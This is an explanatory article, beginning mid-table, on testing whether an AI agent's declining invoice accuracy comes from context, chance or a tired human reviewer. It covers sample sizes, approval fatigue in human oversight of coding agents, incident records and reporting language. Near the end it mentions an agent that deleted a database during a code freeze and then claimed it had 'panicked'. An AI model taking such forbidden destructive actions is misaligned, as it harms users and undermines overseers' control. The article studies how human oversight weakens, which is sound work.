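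| Harder late invoices | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chance | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

If the session is tired rather than the model, as someone could argue, a fresh context should help, but so should resting the old session. Only fatigue or chance would explain an improvement after a wait, and an overseer can use the unchanged repeat to tell which it was.

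Real failures can have several causes, so an error rate might fall only to 8%. If earlier errors turn out to matter, the accountant may want to know which one was responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that reruns one step of a job at a time and measures how much the final results change.

### How many invoices the tests need

Small tests can easily mislead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

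$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For error rates of 4% and 12%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.144 / 0.0064, or about 176 invoices per condition, and a slightly more accurate formula gives 180. With 180 invoices per condition, the accountant should expect about 7 errors in one and 22 in the other. With 50, the accountant should expect 2 and 6, and the test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Telling 12% from 8% takes about 880 invoices per condition.

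Using the same invoices in both conditions lets the accountant look only at those whose result changed. Suppose 17 invoices are wrong only in the long session and 2 are wrong only in the fresh context. If the context made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Liu used this method, called McNemar's test, to compare answers to the general knowledge questions.

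Making seven comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The accountant should confirm the apparent cause on new invoices before rebuilding anything.

### When the reviewer gets tired

The accountant may be the one who is tired. Suppose the agent misfiles 16% of invoices in both the morning and the afternoon. If the accountant catches three quarters of the mistakes in the morning but only one quarter in the afternoon, 4% of the morning's invoices and 12% of the afternoon's will stay misfiled, although the agent hasn't changed.

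People do pay less attention during long sessions with AI agents. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through the session, each tester received a planted request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length.

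Anthropic used these results to argue for making the automatic checker the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which could explain part of the drop. Still, the detection rate fell by more than two thirds, probably much more than most users would expect.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe. People reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything.

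Approval can also become a habit over months, which a night's sleep wouldn't fix. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, so the reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the agents' code got better.

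*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports, and 80 of those 105 involved automatic approval. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

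A high approval or override rate doesn't prove that anyone was tired. Hospital doctors and nurses can override more than 90% of the warnings from medication software, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may also be the right response to a useless warning.

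In a survey of 1,488 US workers, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it too much (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that work requiring a lot of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue.

### How a tired user can make a model look worse

A tired user may also write shorter prompts. In the morning the accountant might write "classify this by the date of service, and flag anything over $5,000", and by late afternoon only "next" or "fix it". In a small study, *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), heavy chatbot users complained about having to keep retyping the same requirements. Such users may well stop including them at some point.

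Vague prompts can make the output much worse. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) reports that when models received vague requests to keep improving their code, some made it more than 30 times longer, and almost none of it was still correct. A user who saw this decline over a long session might conclude that the model was worn out.

Missed mistakes stay in the context, where the model may copy them. The reviewer's fatigue would then cause a real decline in the model's work. Correcting the mistakes in the context would fix this, but the accountant would have to notice that the first uncorrected ones date from just after lunch.

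The accountant can test for all this by using the same written prompt all day and having a second person check the invoices in random order, without knowing which ones came late in the day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the accountant's detection rate falls from 75% to 25%, about 15 planted errors in the morning and 15 in the afternoon should be enough to show the drop.

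A rested reviewer can also miss an error by running the wrong test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect, and they were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they found one.

### Which records to keep

All of these tests require someone to have kept the context. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs: the system prompt, the user's prompts, everything the agent read, its reasoning and actions, and the time of each step. To recreate the failure, the investigator also needs the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, the temperature, any random seeds, and the state of the agent's tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Change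 logs show whether someone updated the system shortly before the trouble began.

For each invoice, the accountant should also keep the original answer, any corrections and the name of the person who checked it. Running a fixed set of 180 invoices in new sessions every month would give a dated baseline for spotting later changes.

People who use closed services can't collect all of this. They usually can't see the full system prompt, the model's internal activity, which server handled a request, or whether the company was running an experiment on their account. They may see only a summary of the reasoning, and an old version may no longer be available. In the spring of 2026, three separate changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". A user could have found that starting a new session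 helped, but couldn't have traced the problem to a faulty deletion routine.

Companies can look up more about a failure if they get a report in time. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI can find the logs for a conversation if the user sends its ID. They also note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, so the evidence may be gone if a user waits two months to complain.

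### How to report the failure

An incident report should describe the behavior first, then name the cause only if someone has tested it. "The agent got tired after 200 invoices" leaves out what the agent did and names an untested cause. If the tests suggest copied errors, the accountant could write: "The agent misfiled 12% of invoices after the first 200, up from 4%. The rate returned to 4% when we corrected its earlier mistakes, and waiting an hour made no difference." If nobody has run the tests, the second sentence should be "We don't know the cause."

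The Associated Press tells journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, according to Meir in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. "The agent panicked" breaks this rule, as does "it's actually excited to help you," an example the language writer Mignon Fogarty gives in PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*.

A complete ban on human terms would be hard to follow, and it could hide what users reported. Ezell and colleagues instead use "cognitive error" as a category for observable flaws, such as overlooking an important input, and state that the term doesn't imply a human-like mental state. A journalist can likewise write that users "compared the decline to fatigue", which reports the comparison without endorsing it.

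The same approach works when the human term comes from the AI itself. Instead of "The agent panicked and deleted the database", a reporter could write: "The agent deleted the database during a code freeze. When the user asked why, it generated the explanation that it had 'panicked', which nobody has tested."
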